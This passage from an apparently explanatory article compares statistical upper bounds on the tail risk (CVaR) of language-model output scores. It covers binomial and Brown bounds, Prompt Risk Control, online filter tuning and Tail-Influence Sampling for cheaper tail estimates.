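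CVaR − estimate ≤ max(√(12 × CVaR × L/(5k)), 3L/k) + CVaR × (√(L/(2k)) + L/(3k)).

The right-hand side contains the true CVaR instead of the full range of the scores, so the error is smaller for models with low scores. According to the paper, the formula isn't immediately useful for computation because the true CVaR is unknown. But an evaluator can solve the inequality numerically for the largest CVaR that satisfies it.

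There is also a simple bound that uses the formula for pass/fail scores. Fix a cutoff c before seeing the data. No score is higher than c if it is below the cutoff, or higher than 1 if it is above. If p is the share of outputs above c, it follows that

CVaR ≤ c + (1 − c) × min(1, p/(1 − α)).

Replacing p with its exact binomial upper limit gives a bound with guaranteed coverage. To compare the methods, take the earlier model with 10 outputs at 0.9 and 990 at 0.05. Its estimated CVaR at α = 0.95 is 0.22, and the upper bounds at 95% confidence are:

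| Method | Upper bound |
|---|---|
| Bootstrap percentile (coverage not guaranteed) | 0.31 |
| Binomial limit with c = 0.1 | 0.40 |
| *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* | 0.74 |
| Brown, if the scores vary slightly around 0.9 and 0.05 | 0.86 |
| 1956 inequality | 0.96 |

The binomial bound does well because the sample estimates the share of high scores quite precisely. The 1956 inequality allows for the same error ε at every score, which is far more than necessary near the top of the distribution. In this example it allows for 39 unseen outputs per 1,000 with a score of 1, whereas the binomial limit allows for about 17 per 1,000 above the cutoff, including the 10 observed. The binomial bound also works in samples where the 1956 inequality gives no information. If none of 100 prompts scores above 0.1, the binomial bound is 0.63 at α = 0.95 and 0.37 at α = 0.90.

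It counts every output above the cutoff c as a 1, so the bound is loose when many outputs score just above c. All of these bounds assume independent prompts.

### Choosing prompts and controlling a deployed model

A guaranteed bound can also be used to select prompts. Prompt Risk Control (Zollo et al., 2024) tests several candidate prompts, such as the 25 combinations of five instructions and five worked examples. For each candidate, the method computes an upper bound on every quantile of the loss, averages those bounds over the tail to bound CVaR, and keeps the candidate if the CVaR bound is below a chosen limit. The organisation can then use the same data to pick the most helpful of the remaining prompts.

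Zollo and colleagues offer several ways to bound the quantiles. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov method allows the same error everywhere, as the 1956 inequality does. The Berk–Jones method allows less error at the extremes, so it suits CVaR better. The guarantee has to hold for all the selected prompts at once, so a longer list of candidates requires a larger sample. With the 1956 inequality, a Bonferroni correction for 25 candidates raises the minimum useful sample at α = 0.95 from about 600 to about 1,240.

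The basic guarantee requires test data drawn independently from the same distribution as the deployed model's inputs. Zollo and colleagues extended some of their bounds to cases where the two distributions differ, but users' behaviour can keep changing after deployment. The online method of Chen and colleagues (2026) drops the assumption altogether. It adjusts a filter after every reply:

1. Score the reply that the filter let through. Call the score R.
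2. Compute c + (R − c)⁺/(1 − α), the expression from the minimum formula, with the current guess c for the quantile.
3. Make the filter stricter if the result is above the target CVaR, and looser if it is below.
4. Update c using all the scores so far.

The CVaR of the first T replies is at most the target plus a constant divided by √T, even if an adversary chooses the inputs. Similar methods for an ordinary average have an error that shrinks faster, as 1/T. Chen and colleagues attribute the slower rate for CVaR to the difficulty of learning about rare events.

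For scores between 0 and 1 and α = 0.95, the published formulas give an excess of about 114/√T, plus a term that shrinks as 1/T. The excess stays above 1 for the first 13,000 replies, so the guarantee is uninformative until then, and it takes about 1.3 million replies to bring the excess below 0.1. These figures describe the worst case, and the actual excess can be much smaller. A service with millions of replies a day would reach 1.3 million within a day, but a small deployment gets no useful guarantee.

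The two methods' guarantees also cover different replies. Prompt Risk Control bounds the CVaR of a population of future replies, provided that they resemble the test data. The online method bounds the CVaR of replies that users have already received, as measured by the scorer, and its guarantee does not extend to future replies.

### Getting more from a small budget

The easiest remedy for a small sample is a lower tail level. The number of prompts needed for 10 tail scores grows in proportion to 1/(1 − α), while the minimum sample for the 1956 inequality grows with its square:

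| α | Prompts for 10 tail scores | Prompts before the 1956 inequality gives any information (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 50 | 38 |
| 0.90 | 100 | 150 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 600 |
| 0.975 | 400 | 2,397 |
| 0.99 | 1,000 | 14,979 |

With 100 prompts, an interval at α = 0.80 is much more trustworthy than one at α = 0.95, but it describes a tail that includes milder outputs.

Evaluators can also reduce the standard error by choosing which prompts to test. In the earlier example, 1% of real prompts are adversarial, a fifth of those produce a severe reply, and CVaR at α = 0.95 is 0.084. A random sample of 1,000 prompts produces about two severe replies and gives a standard error of 0.024. Testing 500 adversarial and 500 ordinary prompts instead, and weighting each group by its true share of traffic, cuts the standard error to 0.003.

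That gain assumes that ordinary prompts are harmless. If none of 500 ordinary prompts produces a severe reply, the failure rate on ordinary prompts could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence, which would add about 0.10 to CVaR. With 990 ordinary prompts, the possible addition falls to about 0.05. Shifting the sample toward adversarial prompts therefore measures known failures more precisely but makes it harder to rule out unknown ones.

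The same idea applies to the steps of a long run. *Tail-Influence Sampling for CVaR Policy Evaluation* (Bourigault, Ji and colleagues, 2026) studies workflows that an evaluator can restart from any intermediate point. For example, a model answers a multiple-choice question and then reviews its answer several times. The evaluator can set up a situation such as "the current answer is C, with confidence 0.7" and sample only the next response instead of a complete run. With 10 possible answers, 9 confidence levels and the starting point, there are 91 situations to sample from.

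Which of them deserve the most samples? If situation g gets a share w_g of N samples, the variance of the estimated CVaR is approximately

(1/N) × the sum of σ_g²/w_g over all situations,

where σ_g measures how much a single response in situation g can move CVaR. The variance is lowest when each share is proportional to σ_g. In one constructed example, ten situations occur equally often and have equally variable outcomes, but only one of them can lead to a result in the tail. The best allocation then has a tenth of the variance of an equal split. Tail-Influence Sampling estimates the σ_g as follows:

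1. Take a small pilot sample of the same size in every situation.
2. Use it to estimate the distribution of final results and the cutoff for the worst tenth.
3. Calculate how far each pilot response would move CVaR, and take the standard deviation for each situation as σ_g.
4. Spend most of the remaining budget in proportion to σ_g and spread the rest evenly. Compute CVaR from these new samples only.

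On CliffWalking, a simulated grid in which an agent can slip off a cliff, the method's mean squared error was 76% lower than with complete runs on the same budget, and 41% lower than when situations were sampled according to how often they occur.

The plain method was less reliable with language models, because a small pilot can miss a rare but serious response, and the method then gives that situation too few samples. On multiple-choice questions with six calls per run, its error was 38% higher than an equal split's for Qwen3-4B and 77% higher for GLM4-32B. Bourigault and colleagues therefore also tested an anchored version, which averages the tail-based shares with shares based on how often each situation occurs. The anchored version's error was between 6% and 9% of the equal split's, and it was the most accurate method for five of the six models.

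They then kept the design fixed and tested it on new questions about financial reports. For Phi-4-mini with six calls per run, the anchored version's error was 29% to 64% of the error from complete runs. This kind of error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of samples, so complete runs would need about 1.6 to 3.4 times the budget to match it. For Qwen3-4B with three calls per run and the larger budgets, complete runs were more accurate.

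The gain doesn't always come from aiming samples at the tail. If fewer than 10% of runs fall short of a perfect result, the worst tenth contains all the imperfect runs plus some perfect ones. CVaR then depends only on the mean, just as it depends only on the failure rate when pass/fail failures are rare, so the best allocation for the mean is also the best for CVaR. On the financial questions, an allocation based on the mean was significantly more accurate than the tail-based one in 15 of 16 settings. On multiple-choice questions scored with a heavy penalty for confident mistakes, the tail-based allocation was more accurate in 23 of 24. The pilot gives both allocations, and the tail-based one is worth using only if they differ clearly. Following this rule gave the better design, or an equally good one, in 141 of 148 settings.

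These experiments drew from responses collected in advance, so they don't show the cost of running the method live. They also treated each question as a separate workflow and measured the worst tenth of runs on that question. The method therefore reduces the error from randomness in the model's responses, but not the error from testing only 50 questions.
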